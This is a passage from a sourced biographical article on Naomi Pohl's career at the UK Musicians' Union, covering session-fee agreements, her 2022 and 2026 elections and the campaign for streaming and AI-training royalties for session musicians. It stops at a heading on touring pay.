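# Naomi Pohl: career in the UK Musicians' Union and work as General Secretary

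## The Musicians' Union and Naomi Pohl's posts before 2022

Naomi Pohl is General Secretary of the Musicians' Union (MU), the UK trade union for musicians. In March 2022 she became the first woman to lead it, and in November 2026 she was re-elected for a second five-year term, which begins in March 2027, according to The Stage's *Naomi Pohl re-elected as Musicians’ Union general secretary*. Before 2022 she had worked for the union for 13 years, including a period in charge of its recording and broadcasting work.

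### The union

Twenty musicians founded the union in May 1893 at a meeting in Manchester organised by Joseph Bevir Williams, its first secretary. More than a thousand people joined within a year. The union's first strike was in 1894 at the Court Theatre in Liverpool, where the management wanted to cut the orchestra's pay in return for opening the theatre for part of the summer. Williams led the strike and got most of the players' wages restored. The union took its present name in 1921, when it merged with a rival body for orchestral players.

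The union's membership has risen and fallen with the music trade. Sound films put cinema musicians out of work from the late 1920s, and membership fell to about 7,000 in 1940. By 1990 it was above 40,000. *Naomi Pohl becomes the first woman to be elected General Secretary* (MacMillan, 2022) gives a figure of over 32,000 when Pohl won the post, and the latest figure, for 2024, is 35,879.

Some of these members are employed, for example by an orchestra or a school. Others are freelances who may work for a theatre one week and a record label the next, so the union has no single employer to bargain with on their behalf. The MU therefore negotiates collective agreements with employers or industry bodies to set minimum pay and terms for everyone hired under the agreements. Slides by Kear (2019), who then ran the union's recording and broadcasting work, give its aim as maximising the "employment,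 engagement and income" of musicians working in the UK. Another slide describes a union that protects musicians from "unscrupulous employers, each other and themselves". A minimum rate helps protect musicians from each other by preventing undercutting.

Besides bargaining, the union advises individual members. It has in-house legal staff and offices in six regions, and it publishes standard contracts for gigs. The website menu on the Musicians' Union's *General Secretary Election Hub 2026-27* lists topics including pay for music teachers, orchestral auditions, tax on work abroad, instruments made from endangered species, and a code of conduct for "depping", which means sending a substitute to play your part in a West End show.

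The union also lobbies, often together with the companies it bargains against. UK Music's *This Is Music 2026* (2026) lists the MU and the BPI, the trade body for British record labels, among the ten organisations that campaign jointly under the UK Music name. In the Musicians' Union's *The Musician, Spring 2019* (2019), the members' journal, Pohl's predecessor Horace Trubridge complained that the BPI and other trade bodies had begun to lobby against the EU's Copyright Directive late in the negotiations. Labels and publishers had wanted the directive because one article would help them get more money out of services like YouTube, but three other articles benefited performers and songwriters, potentially at the labels' expense. The trade bodies said they were trying to improve the wording of the YouTube article. Trubridge passed on a more cynical explanation, that they had worked out they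 stood to lose more from the performers' articles than they would gain from their own. Whatever the reason, he wrote, the lobbying had badly damaged relations between the two groups.

Members are supposed to decide what the union asks for. Pohl told Walters (2022), in *MU Column*, that members' conferences form policy and that many committees feed into the Executive Committee, the elected body that governs the union between conferences. Much of what appears in the press under a General Secretary's name is therefore a committee's position.

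### From the Writers' Guild to recording and broadcasting

Pohl became Assistant General Secretary of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, a union for professional writers, in 2006. She moved to the MU in 2009 and rose to National Organiser for Recording and Broadcasting. The dates of that job are unclear, but she must have left it before October 2019, when Music Week reported that Phil Kear had held it "in recent years".

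A featured artist is the named act on a recording, such as a solo singer, a band member or a credited guest. A session musician, or non-featured performer, is hired to play on another act's recording. According to Complete Music Update (2025), featured artists usually negotiate a royalty, whereas orchestral and session players are less likely to be offered one or to have the leverage to demand it. They generally take a one-off fee. The National Organiser's job is largely to secure them a decent fee and further payment if someone reuses the recording.

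Kear's slides set out the common design of MU agreements. The fee covers a session of fixed length and a fixed number of minutes of usable music. In return, the musician grants limited rights, which cover only some uses of the performance. Any other use costs extra.

The union's agreement with the BPI, for example, covers recording sessions. The version that applied to sessions from 1 June 2011 replaced three older agreements. According to ArtsHub's *BPI and Musicians’ Union unveil new agreement*, the standard fee for a non-classical audio session became £120, or £40 an hour, which implies a three-hour session. Musicians signed a one-page form accepting the agreement. They received a separate further fee for each of the following: playing a second instrument, recording extra layers of their own part, working overtime, working unsocial hours and bringing heavy equipment to the studio.

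The label could film the session and use the film for promotion without paying any more. But if the singer later used the recorded strings as a backing track on tour, the MU had the right to negotiate a new fee for the violinist. When a label recorded a concert, a musician who played in it got £45 on top of the performance fee. The £45 covered only non-commercial use, and the musician could negotiate again if the label wanted to sell the recording.

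The deal raised every session fee and gave the labels a broader package of consents at the start, so they could budget with more certainty. The labels also no longer had to pay in advance for backing-track and music-video rights they might never use. In Complete Music Update's *BPI and MU agree on new deal for session musicians* (2011), John Smith, then the union's General Secretary, defended the deal as a response to the record industry's difficulties and hoped it would bring more work. Pohl had been on the staff for about two years by then, but neither report mentions her, so the deal is better credited to the union than to her.

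Session players receive money for reuse by two routes, one of which is the union itself. According to Kear, the uses that the MU licenses for non-featured performers include films, adverts, video games, television programmes and clips in compilation shows. Since July 2011 a royalty department at the union has invoiced the companies and distributed the money to both members and non-members. Finding the right people can be hard because labels, collecting societies and the MU all keep their own databases of who played on what. Kear admitted that these databases are not linked and that their identifying codes do not always match.

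The other route is through PPL, which collects money when broadcasters, shops and nightclubs play recordings. Half goes to the owner of the recording, usually the label, and half to the performers, whose share is split 65 to 35 between featured and non-featured performers. Out of every £100, the owner gets £50, the featured artist or artists get £32.50, and the session players get £17.50 between them, however many there were. If 20 string players shared that £17.50 equally, each would get less than £1.

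This second payment is a form of equitable remuneration, which the law guarantees to performers for certain uses of a recording, whatever their contracts say. Kear traces the right to an international treaty of 1996. In 2013, when the UK extended copyright in sound recordings from 50 years to 70, session musicians also gained a supplementary payment through PPL. Streaming is the major exception to equitable remuneration, and that exception led to Pohl's longest campaign as General Secretary.

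The upfront fee rose only from £120 in 2011 to £130 by 2023, an increase of about 8%. The BPI then offered roughly 38% more for pop sessions and 15% more for classical ones. Pohl told Music Business Worldwide (*Why has the Musicians’ Union in the UK declined a pay rise*) that the union's committee members did not think the offer was good enough to put to a ballot, partly because the labels wanted further rights in exchange, including a buyout of an existing royalty stream. The BPI said the MU had denied its own members a say.

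The two sides settled in late 2024, according to the UK government's *New label-led measures to boost income for UK music creators*. BBC News' *Record labels agree to boost 'insulting' musicians' pay* reported that the standard pop fee would rise from £130 to £182, and the fee for a principal violinist in an orchestra from £92.96 to £106.90. Those are rises of 40% and 15%, almost exactly what the committees had turned down. The published percentages do not show whether the union got a better deal on rights. The new minimums took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to every recording session in the UK, not only those of the big labels, according to BPI's *Targeted support now available for UK catalogue artists, songwriters and session musicians*.

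Agreements in other fields follow the same pattern and can be very detailed. UK Theatre (2025), a trade body for theatres and producers, publishes the rates it agreed with the MU for 2023 to 2026. In commercial theatre, a show's marketing team can use filmed footage of the musicians for four weeks after press night. After that, continued worldwide use costs a monthly payment, which started at £14.49 and rose to £15.82 over the life of the agreement. If the footage is used in a documentary made for profit, a third showing on a main UK channel triggered a fee of £262.50 at the first year's rates. The monthly payment is small, but the producer has to pay again for further use, and the musician keeps some control over the footage.

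### Deputy General Secretary

Pohl moved up from recording and broadcasting to Assistant General Secretary, responsible for the music industry, and then to Deputy General Secretary. The spring 2019 issue of the Musicians' Union journal lists her as deputy, still with "Music Industry" in brackets after the title. That issue went to press before the Brexit deadline of 29 March, so she had the post by then, which fits MacMillan's statement that she spent three years in it. Kear took over as Assistant General Secretary for the music industry in October 2019.

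Pohl is much more likely to have been appointed deputy than elected by members, although one online biography says she was elected. When she won the leadership in 2022, Trubridge told MacMillan that he had had the pleasure of "promoting Naomi up through the ranks", which would be an odd description if she had won a ballot for the deputy post. Pohl has also spoken of being "promoted" at the MU, and Music Week used the same word for Kear's move. By contrast, Cooke (2021), in *Naomi Pohl to run for General Secretary of the Musicians’ Union*, describes the General Secretary's job as an elected position that comes up every five years.

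The International Music Council, a worldwide association of music bodies, elected Pohl to its new Executive Board at its General Assembly in Paris on 28 September 2019. IFCM's *News from the International Music Council* (2019) lists fellow members from countries including Lebanon, Cameroon, Belgium and Iran, and says that the assembly also adopted a work plan for the next two years.

Pohl discussed her career in an interview with Music Week in October 2020, when the magazine put her on its Women in Music Roll of Honour. She said that being a woman in a heavily male-dominated workplace had brought many challenges, in trade unions as well as in music. Early on she had to fight the assumption that she was "there to make the tea when I was there to do a deal". She did not say who had assumed this, or at which union. She also said that colleagues of both sexes had championed her, and singled out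 Trubridge, then her boss, for encouraging and pushing her.

One of Pohl's mentors, Simon Hayward-Tapp, worked on the employers' side of negotiations as head of talent rights at the BBC. When she was in her twenties, he asked her what made a good manager. She guessed that managers had to keep some distance from their teams. He told her she was wrong, and that one of the best managers he knew went to the pub with his team. Her own advice to younger women was to think past the next promotion to the one after it. She said her biggest achievement was running the union's Safe Space service, which takes reports of sexual harassment in the industry.

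By then the Covid-19 closures had wiped out most live work. Pohl called 2020 a "horror show" and said the union had never expected such a crisis. As deputy, she had heard "some really haunting stories of hardship" from individual musicians. In the interview, she does not describe running a relief scheme or leading a negotiation with government, so it would be a guess to credit her personally with the union's response to the pandemic. In March 2022, she put better pay after the pandemic for employed and freelance members first among her priorities.

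Pohl announced her candidacy for the leadership on 4 October 2021, while she was still deputy. Trubridge's term was due to end the following March.

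## Election as General Secretary in 2022 and 2026, and what the office involves

### How the post came open

The election in which Pohl stood took place only because the union had dropped a plan to keep Horace Trubridge in office until 2025. Trubridge was Assistant General Secretary when he was elected General Secretary in 2017. According to PRS for Music's *Musicians Union appoints new general secretary*, he beat Kathy Dyson, a member of the Executive Committee, in a ballot of members that closed on 27 March that year. His five-year term ran to 27 March 2022.

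On 5 February 2020 the Executive Committee voted unanimously to extend Trubridge's term by almost three years. Under a 1992 law on trade unions, a general secretary must win another election to stay on for more than five years, but there is an exception for people close to retirement. Among other conditions, they must have worked full-time for the union for at least ten years, be within five years of retirement age, and have a right under the union's rules to stay until then without standing again. The committee set Trubridge's retirement age at 68, which he would reach on 15 January 2025, and made that the last day of his term. According to Music Week, the committee extended his term because of the "turbulent times" that members were going through. The vote came several weeks before Covid-19 closed British venues, so the committee probably did not mean the pandemic.

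*Musicians Union secretly extends its general secretary* (Lebrecht, 2020), published in April, included part of the minutes. "Secretly" was unfair, since the union had told members about the extension soon after the vote. But the minutes are a little awkward to read. Trubridge reported on his own position and on the legal advice, then stayed for the debate because the committee saw no need for him to leave. The committee also saw no need to postpone the decision until its March meeting. Several members told Lebrecht that they had challenged the extension because members had not voted on it.

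One member, Michael Kidd, took the matter to the Certification Officer, the official who regulates trade unions in Britain. The Certification Officer's *Kidd V Musicians’ Union* (2020) records his argument that nothing in the union's rules entitled a General Secretary to skip an election, so the exception could not apply. Kidd added that even if it did apply, the rules fixed no retirement age, so the state pension age would count instead. Trubridge would reach that age in January 2023, two years before the date the committee had chosen. The committee replied that it could fix the age itself through its power over the General Secretary's terms of employment.

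The hearing of Kidd's complaint was due on 18 November 2020, but a week before it the committee rescinded the extension, without conceding that it had broken any rule. Kidd still wanted a ruling, to stop the union from trying again. The Certification Officer, Sarah Bedwell, struck out the complaint without deciding who was right, because there was no longer a threatened breach. She told Kidd that he or any other member could complain again if the union changed its mind. According to the Certification Officer's *Breach of statutory balloting procedures decision*, an earlier MU General Secretary had stayed in post beyond five years, and that case ended in an enforcement order.

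*Musicians' Union elects Naomi Pohl as first female leader* (Malt, 2022) attributes the union's reversal to the member's complaint and legal advice. Trubridge gave a different account to members in November 2020. He had wanted to recruit enough members for the union to stop relying on "diminishing licensing money", but the pandemic had set this back by at least two years. He thought retiring in 2025 might no longer leave him enough time, so he would stand again in 2022 and, if he won, serve until 2027. Both accounts may be true, but the union changed its position one week before a hearing, so the change looks like a response to the hearing.

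In October 2021, just before Pohl announced her candidacy, Trubridge changed his mind again and said he would not stand. Neither Music Week nor Cooke reported a reason.

### The 2022 contest

All three candidates worked for the union. Pohl's opponents were Stephen Brown, Regional Organiser for the Midlands, and Morris Stemp, an official responsible for orchestras. The contest began with nomination meetings in the union's six regions and ended with a postal ballot of all members. Lunn interviewed all three candidates for the Morning Star, a left-wing daily newspaper, in *The Musicians Union picks its next general secretary*.

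Stemp had spent a decade representing musicians across northern England and then seven years in his national role. He wanted to reform the union's structures and put more effort into workplaces such as venues, orchestras and recording sessions. He objected to a recent rise in subscriptions, which he said had little obvious reason and had hurt morale. He also criticised the election for giving members far too little time to explore the candidates' plans. Each candidate had five minutes to address a regional meeting, followed by ten minutes of questions. He won the nominations of the north of England and of Scotland and Northern Ireland, and told Lunn he would have "packed it in" without them.

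Brown, a songwriter and guitarist who had also worked for three other unions, talked more about money. About 46% of members in his region had received nothing from the government's pandemic income support for the self-employed, and he said experienced professionals were leaving music as a result. He said the MU's subscriptions were among the most expensive of any union, and asked whether it should keep raising them while losing members. He wanted it to campaign harder for teachers and to concentrate on pay and local issues. His model was Sharon Graham, who had recently become leader of Unite, one of Britain's largest unions.

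Some people called Pohl the "continuity candidate", a fair label for Trubridge's deputy, but she replied that she was the "21st-century candidate". She said the union needed to modernise and build better links with session and gigging musicians, whom it badly underrepresented. She also wanted activism to go beyond committees, through "specific campaigns or new initiatives", though she was less specific than Stemp about what should change.

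The clearest disagreement was over lobbying. Stemp accepted that talking to Parliament was useful but said the union got more done by working with members directly. Brown thought the union lobbied too much, because politicians often say the right thing and then don't help. Pohl had launched her campaign by citing her relationships with MPs, industry bodies and other unions as a reason to vote for her. Thangam Debbonaire, then the MP for Bristol West, was one of her supporters.

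Voting closed on 7 March 2022 and the union confirmed Pohl's win that evening. Neither Malt nor MacMillan gives the number of votes or the turnout, so it is hard to say how convincing the win was. In her victory statement, Pohl told those who had voted for someone else, "I hear that you want change."

### The pledges

In the same statement, Pohl set out what she and the union would do during her term:

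- improve pay for employed and freelance members after the pandemic
- tackle the impact of Brexit
- "fix streaming"
- meet the objectives of the union's Equality Action Plan and of UK Music's ten-point plan on diversity
- continue the work to eliminate discrimination and harassment from the industry
- launch a new music education campaign
- move arts funding back up the union's lobbying agenda

None of these promises included a figure or a deadline. Those on education and arts funding were also the easiest to keep, because they committed the union only to campaigning.

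Pohl already knew music education from her first job at the MU, representing music teachers in London. As a candidate she told Lunn that the campaign would seek better rights and conditions for teachers and equal access to lessons for children. She argued that if only some children can learn an instrument, the profession will stay unequal too. In September 2022 she told Walters that the union wanted universal access to music education. She complained that provision was patchy and that too many teachers were on zero-hour contracts, which guarantee them no work. The one concrete development she mentioned was a commitment in Wales to review the pay and conditions of visiting music teachers, and she wanted the other UK nations to do the same.

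Four years later the union was still campaigning on access to music education in schools, and people other than Pohl had taken up the subject. The Musicians' Union's *Xenia Horne Addresses TUC Congress on the Future of Music Education* (2026) is based on a speech that Horne, a member of the Executive Committee, gave to the annual gathering of British trade unions. It is unclear how much the campaigning has changed for pupils or teachers.

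Pohl told Lunn that the union needed to return to the subject of arts funding because this money "funds and pays for most musicians". She saw it as a way to restore stability after the pandemic. The results are again unclear, and it would be wrong to credit her with any particular funding decision.

### What a General Secretary can decide

Pohl told Walters that she leads the union "in conjunction with" the Executive Committee. Under the Musicians' Union's *MU Rules* (2025), however, the committee has authority over the General Secretary, who runs the administration, attends the committee's meetings and carries out the duties it directs. The committee can change those duties.

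Each region elects one committee member for every 1,500 union members, with a minimum of two and a maximum of seven. The committee can also reserve two seats for each of the following groups if its share of seats after the regional elections is smaller than its share of the UK population: women, disabled members, LGBT+ members, members under 30 and members from the "Global Majority". Nobody who has worked for the union in the previous five years can stand, so staff cannot sit on the committee that supervises them.

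The committee, not the General Secretary, has the power to call and end strikes. It also appoints the deputy and assistant general secretaries and sets their pay. If the same rule applied in 2019, Pohl became deputy by appointment.

The policy-making conference meets every two years. The regions elect one delegate for every 500 members, or about 70 at the latest membership figure. Conference decisions bind the committee "as far as is practicable", which leaves it some discretion. Changing the union's rules normally requires a conference or a ballot of members, but the committee can change a rule by itself if a change in the law has made that rule unlawful.

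This leaves the General Secretary with few formal powers of her own, mostly administrative ones. Members need her permission to speak for the union or use its logo, and she decides which staff officials attend conference. She would gain the Executive Committee's much greater powers in the unlikely event that most of the regional committees demanded a special conference within a 60-day period and that conference removed the entire Executive Committee. She would hold those powers until members elected a new one.

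She has strong job security because the committee cannot dismiss her. It can suspend her if at least 75% of all its serving members vote that she is unable or unwilling to do the job properly or has brought the union into disrepute. It must then put her removal to a ballot of the union's members. A simple majority of those voting would remove her and bar her from standing for any union office again. Without that majority, she would return to work.

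Pohl also told Walters that a General Secretary makes promises during the election and delivers them over the five-year term. However, a General Secretary cannot guarantee that delivery. In the session-fee talks, for example, it was committee members who judged the record labels' offer too low. Her influence depends heavily on persuading the committee and on being the person ministers and journalists hear from.

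Speaking to government is a large part of the job. For example, the union joined the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers, in making the case for musicians to a parliamentary inquiry into streaming. Pohl sometimes meets politicians herself. In September 2022 she said she had recently met Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and found him keen to help get musicians a better deal on working in Europe.

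Starmer later became prime minister, and Pohl was still asking for that deal in September 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced him. This lends some support to Brown's point about politicians. She told Jarvis (2026), in *Andy Burnham ‘gets it’ on challenges facing musicians*, that there had been some concern that Starmer's government favoured the AI sector over the creative industries. She was more hopeful about Burnham, who she said "gets a lot of the issues".

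### Re-election in 2026

The Musicians' Union scheduled its next leadership election to run from October 2026 to March 2027. The way candidates get onto the ballot had changed since 2022. Under the 2025 rules, they collect nominations from individual members over at least eight weeks and normally need 50. A candidate must also have been a member or employee of the union continuously for the previous five years. If only one person qualifies, that person takes the post without a ballot.

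The Stage reported on 26 November 2026 that Pohl had secured a second term. It is unclear whether she had an opponent or whether members voted.

Her programme for the second term is not clear either, but two months earlier she had told Jarvis what she wanted from the government: easier touring in the EU, new rights for musicians when companies use their recordings to train AI, and a good settlement for the BBC. The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027, about nine months into her new term, and the next one will shape the broadcaster for a decade.

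Pohl argues that the BBC should have stable funding from the licence fee, which households pay to watch live television. She wants everybody to get the same service, rather than a two-tier one in which subscribers get better programmes or access. She also wants the BBC to go beyond its existing commitments on how it uses AI.

The union has a direct interest in the outcome of the government's review of the BBC charter because the BBC runs orchestras. A poor settlement could threaten the jobs of members like Alex Gascoine of the BBC Scottish Symphony Orchestra, who chaired the union's Executive Committee when Pohl took office. The review was still under way when Pohl spoke to Jarvis.

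## Getting musicians paid when recordings are streamed

Pohl promised to "fix streaming", the main source of income in recorded music. Streaming accounted for 78% of UK consumer spending on recorded music in 2022, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *The potential economic impact of ER on performers and the music market* (2024), where "ER" stands for equitable remuneration. Session musicians usually get none of this money because they are paid only a fee for the original session. Pohl has campaigned to change that since 2020. So far the union has won higher session fees but no share of streaming income.

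### Where the subscription money goes

According to the *Music and streaming final report* from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, most streaming services pool their revenue in each country and pay for each track based on its share of all streams there. Your subscription therefore doesn't go directly to the artists you play. If everyone listened twice as much for the same subscription, each stream would earn half as much.

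Every £100 of revenue divides roughly like this:

1. The service keeps £30.
2. Publishers and songwriters get £15 for the use of the song.
3. The owner of the recording, usually a label, gets the remaining £55.
4. The label owes the featured artist a royalty under their contract. At a rate of 26%, the royalty is about £14, which leaves the label about £41.
5. The session musicians get nothing.

The figure for the service's share comes from the Intellectual Property Office. The £15 figure for songs comes from the CMA's *Music streaming report published*, which puts the equivalent share in 2008 at 8%.

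Pohl told The Strad in 2025 that services pay out around 70% of their revenue to the owners of music rights, but that most of this money never reaches musicians. The figures above support her claim. Even if publishers took none of the £15, songwriters and featured artists together would get only about £29 of the £70.

The featured artist may not receive the £14 either. A label usually pays an advance when it signs an artist, then keeps the artist's royalties until these cover the advance and the recording costs. The CMA gives an example of an artist with a £50,000 advance, a 25% royalty and a million UK streams a month. On UK streaming income alone, that artist would start receiving royalties in the sixth year. With half as many streams, the artist would still be waiting after ten years, though they would not have to repay the advance. The producer's royalty, typically 3% to 5%, also comes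 out of the artist's share.

The CMA estimated that 12 million UK streams in 2021, or a million a month, would earn an artist about £12,000, and that fewer than 1% of artists reached that level. In an earlier interview with Pohl, Jarvis reported polling for the union in which 80% of musicians and other music creators earned less than £200 a month from streaming.

### Why the law guarantees a share of radio income only

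Performers cannot waive their right to equitable remuneration when a radio station plays a recording. They can transfer it only to a collecting society such as PPL, so a label cannot take it from them in a contract. The Intellectual Property Office traces the right to a 1961 international convention. The right entered UK law in 1996, when the UK implemented an EU directive.

The 1996 treaty that Kear cites also gave performers a separate right over on-demand use, which applies to streaming. Nobody can make a recording available on demand without the performers' consent, but performers usually sign this right away. Featured artists exchange it for a royalty and session musicians for a one-off fee. The UK adopted the right without extending its rules on equitable remuneration to it, so a session musician who has signed it away has no further claim.

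The distinction between radio and streaming is easiest to defend when listeners choose each track, but streaming services also offer ready-made playlists and artist "radio", and keep playing music after the listener's selection ends. At a parliamentary hearing in 2021, Trubridge argued that the law should treat streaming as a communication to the public, the broad category that includes broadcasting. According to Record of the Day's *MU and The Ivors Academy optimistic about a fairer deal for musicians*, he also said that only record label employees could still earn money from recordings.

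### What a guaranteed share would change

The table compares two royalty contracts against a guaranteed performers' share on the same terms as radio, for a recording that brings its label £100 from streaming. It assumes that the artist has already paid off the advance, and it ignores the producer's royalty.

| Who gets the £100 | Older contract (10% royalty) | Modern contract (26% royalty) | Guaranteed share | Guaranteed share after an assumed 10% collection fee |
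|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | £90 | £74 | £50 | £45 |
| Featured artist | £10 | £26 | £32.50 | £29.25 |
| Session musicians, between them | £0 | £0 | £17.50 | £15.75 |
| Collecting society | £0 | £0 | £0 | £10 |

The rates come from the Intellectual Property Office. The 10% royalty is a simplified figure for pre-digital contracts. The 26% is close to the CMA's 2021 average of 26.3% for all UK artists signed to the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner). New contracts for more than one track averaged 23.3%. The last two columns assume that streaming follows PPL's splits for broadcasting, that the guarantee covers every stream and that services keep paying labels as much as before.

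After the collection fee, an artist on the modern contract gains only £3.25. The session musicians gain £15.75, and the label loses £29. But an artist still paying off an advance would gain much more, because the label would keep the artist's whole £26 under the contract, whereas the guaranteed £29.25 would go straight to the artist.

The Intellectual Property Office reports that those it consulted broadly agreed it was undesirable to guarantee payment on every stream at the current ratio between featured artists and session musicians. Discussion had moved on to two smaller schemes. One would cover only the listening that most resembles radio, which the office assumed, for illustration, to be 35% of streams. Under that scheme, the session musicians' £15.75 would fall to about £5.50.

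The other scheme comes from Spain, where streaming services pay performers directly, on top of what they pay labels. At an assumed rate of 5% of streaming revenue, UK session musicians would share about £13 million a year and featured artists about £25 million. The services would lose about £42 million. Labels would lose nothing at first, but the services might try to recover the money from them in their next negotiations.

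### From petition to parliamentary inquiry

Pohl was still deputy in May 2020 when the union and the Ivors Academy, with live music shut down, formed an alliance to "Keep Music Alive" and fix streaming. *Fix Streaming Campaign* (Pohl and Hunt, 2020) set out the case for a petition asking the government to review streaming revenue and how the industry distributes royalties. Crispin Hunt chaired the academy at the time. The petition had more than 13,000 signatures after just over a month. Artists were running a separate Twitter campaign, #BrokenRecord, founded by Tom Gray of the band Gomez.

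In October 2020, the House of Commons committee on culture and media opened an inquiry into streaming. Trubridge gave evidence for the union. After the hearing, Pohl contrasted the major labels' record profits with the position of the union's members.

The committee reported on 15 July 2021, and the House of Commons' *Music streaming must modernise. Is anybody listening?* (2021) summarises its findings. Royalty rates ranged from about 20% for the average modern artist to as little as 2% on historic contracts. In a survey by a campaign for performers' pay, half the performers said they received nothing from streaming. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer it, but the result fits the way session contracts work.

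The committee's first recommendation was a legal right to equitable remuneration for streaming. Labels would still license their recordings directly to the services, and performers would receive an additional payment through their collecting societies.

The government replied in September 2021 with a programme of research and working groups. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP on the committee, tried to change the law anyway with a private member's bill that would have introduced equitable remuneration for streaming, among other reforms. The Commons debated it in December 2021, but it went no further. Trubridge still led the union at that point, so Pohl had campaigned as a deputy and public advocate.

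### The competition study of 2022

The committee had also asked for a study of the major labels' market power, and the CMA began one in January 2022. Pohl was leading the union by the time the study ended. According to a UK Parliament transcript, she gave evidence to the Commons committee on 15 November 2022, alongside Geoff Taylor of the BPI. Complete Music Update's *Artist remuneration remains a key sticking point* (2022) reported progress on transparency and data but continuing disagreement about pay.

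The CMA's findings, published two weeks later, did not help the union. It concluded that neither labels nor streaming services were likely to be making significant excess profits that they could share with creators. Contracts had also improved, with the average royalty in new major-label deals rising from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021. The CMA decided against a fuller investigation because more competition was unlikely to release more money for artists.

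The evidence on profits has a large gap, though, because the CMA could compare return on capital with cost of capital only for Sony and Warner. It left out Universal, the largest of the three labels, because Universal valued its assets so low in its management accounts that the result was not credible.

The CMA also left policymakers to decide whether the existing split of streaming revenue was fair. The union's complaint was mainly about that split. Labels can earn ordinary profits and still pay session musicians nothing from streaming.

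### The labels' case and the reply

The labels' main objections, reported in the Intellectual Property Office's research of February 2024, were that a guaranteed share would weaken their position in negotiations with streaming services and so might leave less money to divide. The Council of Music Makers, an alliance that includes the MU, replied that Parliament could write the law to protect the labels' bargaining position. The Intellectual Property Office took no side and modelled the schemes as if the total amount of money stayed the same.

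Another objection is that labels would invest less in new artists. In one of the office's examples, a label spends £150,000 on an artist whose recordings bring in £240,000, for a profit of £90,000. A guaranteed share of all streaming income would turn this into a loss of about £13,000. If the guarantee covered only 35% of streams, the label would still make about £54,000. The BPI has said that only about one in ten of the labels' investments breaks even, so they rely on the successful ones to pay for the rest. According to the CMA's figures, though, 30% to 40% of the major labels' active UK artists make a profit worldwide.

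The argument about investment is weaker for old recordings. According to the CMA, 86% of UK streams in 2021 were of music more than a year old. The labels often recovered their costs on these recordings long ago, although they use the income to pay for new acts.

A guaranteed share could also hurt artists who release their own music. They typically keep about 90% of the income, so a 50% guarantee would give them nothing extra, but they would have to share their income with session musicians and pay part of the collection fee. In the office's example, a self-releasing artist with £30,000 of income keeps £27,000 now but would keep £23,941, or 11% less, under the version limited to 35% of streams. This is awkward for a union, which may represent both the singer who loses money and the guitarist who gains it. A scheme on the Spanish model would avoid the problem because the money would come from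 the streaming service.

Collection would also be expensive. Streaming services play 40 to 50 million different tracks a month, compared with tens of thousands on radio and television, and someone would have to identify the musicians on each one.

On 19 February 2024, the day the research came out, the minister Julia Lopez told the Commons committee that the government did not intend to apply the broadcast model to on-demand streaming. According to ArtsProfessional, she called it "not a low cost or low risk fix". The Council of Music Makers objected in its *CMM statement on the IPO report on ER and streaming* that no decision should be based on such "ambiguous findings". The council had a point, since the research did not settle the dispute over whether the total would fall. But the research did give the government good reason to be wary of the full broadcast model.

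### The working group and the labels' commitments

The government instead offered a working group on creators' pay, which it announced in May 2023 and which first met in spring 2024. The UK government's *Creator Remuneration Working Group Membership* (2024) lists Pohl as a member, along with executives from Universal, Spotify, Amazon and YouTube. The group met six times, four of them under the Labour government that took office in July 2024.

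In March 2025 the union said that the recent rise in session fees was not enough, given how much the industry was gaining from streaming (Vioque, 2025, *Session Musicians Need Streaming Revenue Fix, Union Says*). In April, players in more than 20 orchestras signed an open letter with the union demanding that the government act on the lack of streaming royalties.

The outcome came on 22 July 2025. It was a set of principles that the BPI recommended to its members, and the three major labels promised to follow them. The labels estimated that their programmes would be worth tens of millions of pounds to creators by 2030. The principles, set out in the BPI's *Economics of Music Streaming* (2025), cover three groups:

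- **Older artists.** Labels should disregard unpaid advances on contracts from before 2000, so that artists who have had no further advance since then start to receive royalties. They should also reply to requests to renegotiate old contracts within 60 days and act in good faith.
- **Songwriters.** Labels should help with the costs of attending writing sessions that they organise. Warner and Universal promised £75 a day plus expenses.
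- **Session musicians.** Labels should pay at least the minimum fees in the BPI's latest agreement with the MU.

Much of this was not new, since the CMA had reported in 2022 that all three major labels had voluntarily written off old advances. Artists who benefit still receive royalties at the rate in their contract, which may be very low. A label can reply to a request within 60 days and still refuse to raise the rate.

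The BPI and the MU had already agreed the higher session fees seven months earlier, according to a letter from the DCMS, the government's culture department. The rise gives a pop musician £52 more for each standard session, but the fee doesn't depend on how many times the recording is streamed.

The Music Producers Guild's *Creator Remuneration Working Group Outcome* (2025) includes a response from the Council of Music Makers, which says the government had agreed the principles with the BPI and the independent labels' trade body. Pohl took part in the talks, but the package is better described as the labels' offer than as a deal she made.

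The government accepted that the package left a gap, recognising "ongoing concerns, particularly in relation to session musicians" in a statement to the UK Parliament. It called a further meeting for September 2025 and promised to review the effect of the principles after a year. It is unclear what came of the meeting.

In January 2026, the union was again promoting a Fix Streaming petition. That April, in *Music*, the minister Murray (2026) answered a parliamentary question on creators' pay by pointing to the principles and the higher session fees. In September 2026, after the year was up, Pohl told Jarvis that session musicians still got "absolutely nothing" from streaming.

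### The same argument about AI

Pohl thinks musicians are about to lose out in the same way again. In that interview she said that AI developers first trained on huge catalogues of music without permission, but that labels such as Warner were now licensing their catalogues to them. Most artists signed their contracts before generative AI existed, so the contracts set no royalty for training. With streaming, she said, the labels chose the lowest royalty rate in the contract. She wants artists to get half the money from the AI deals, but the terms are secret, and she said session musicians get nothing.

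Pohl wants a new right that would oblige a label or an AI developer to ask musicians for permission and pay them. The history of streaming suggests that a right to give or refuse permission would not be enough on its own. Performers already have the right to refuse on-demand use, and they routinely sign it away to get the work. A right to payment that they could not sign away, like the one for radio, would protect session musicians better.

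The union also opposes a copyright exception that would let developers train AI on recordings without permission. In December 2024, the government consulted on an exception that would have applied unless copyright owners opted out. Ministers later stopped calling it their preferred option. Pohl was still asking for stronger copyright law in September 2026, and it is unclear whether Burnham's government will revive the exception.

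## Live work, touring and safety at work

Most musicians earn too little from recordings to live on, so they also need paid live work. Pohl told MPs on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 3 February 2026 that this was getting harder, partly because record labels now put less money into tours. Labels used to subsidise tours because touring promoted records, but records now earn artists so little that tours have to make money themselves. The transcript of the hearing, *State of play* (2026), also includes evidence from the singer Kate Nash and from Hanna Madalska-Gayer of the Association of British Orchestras.

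### What touring pays

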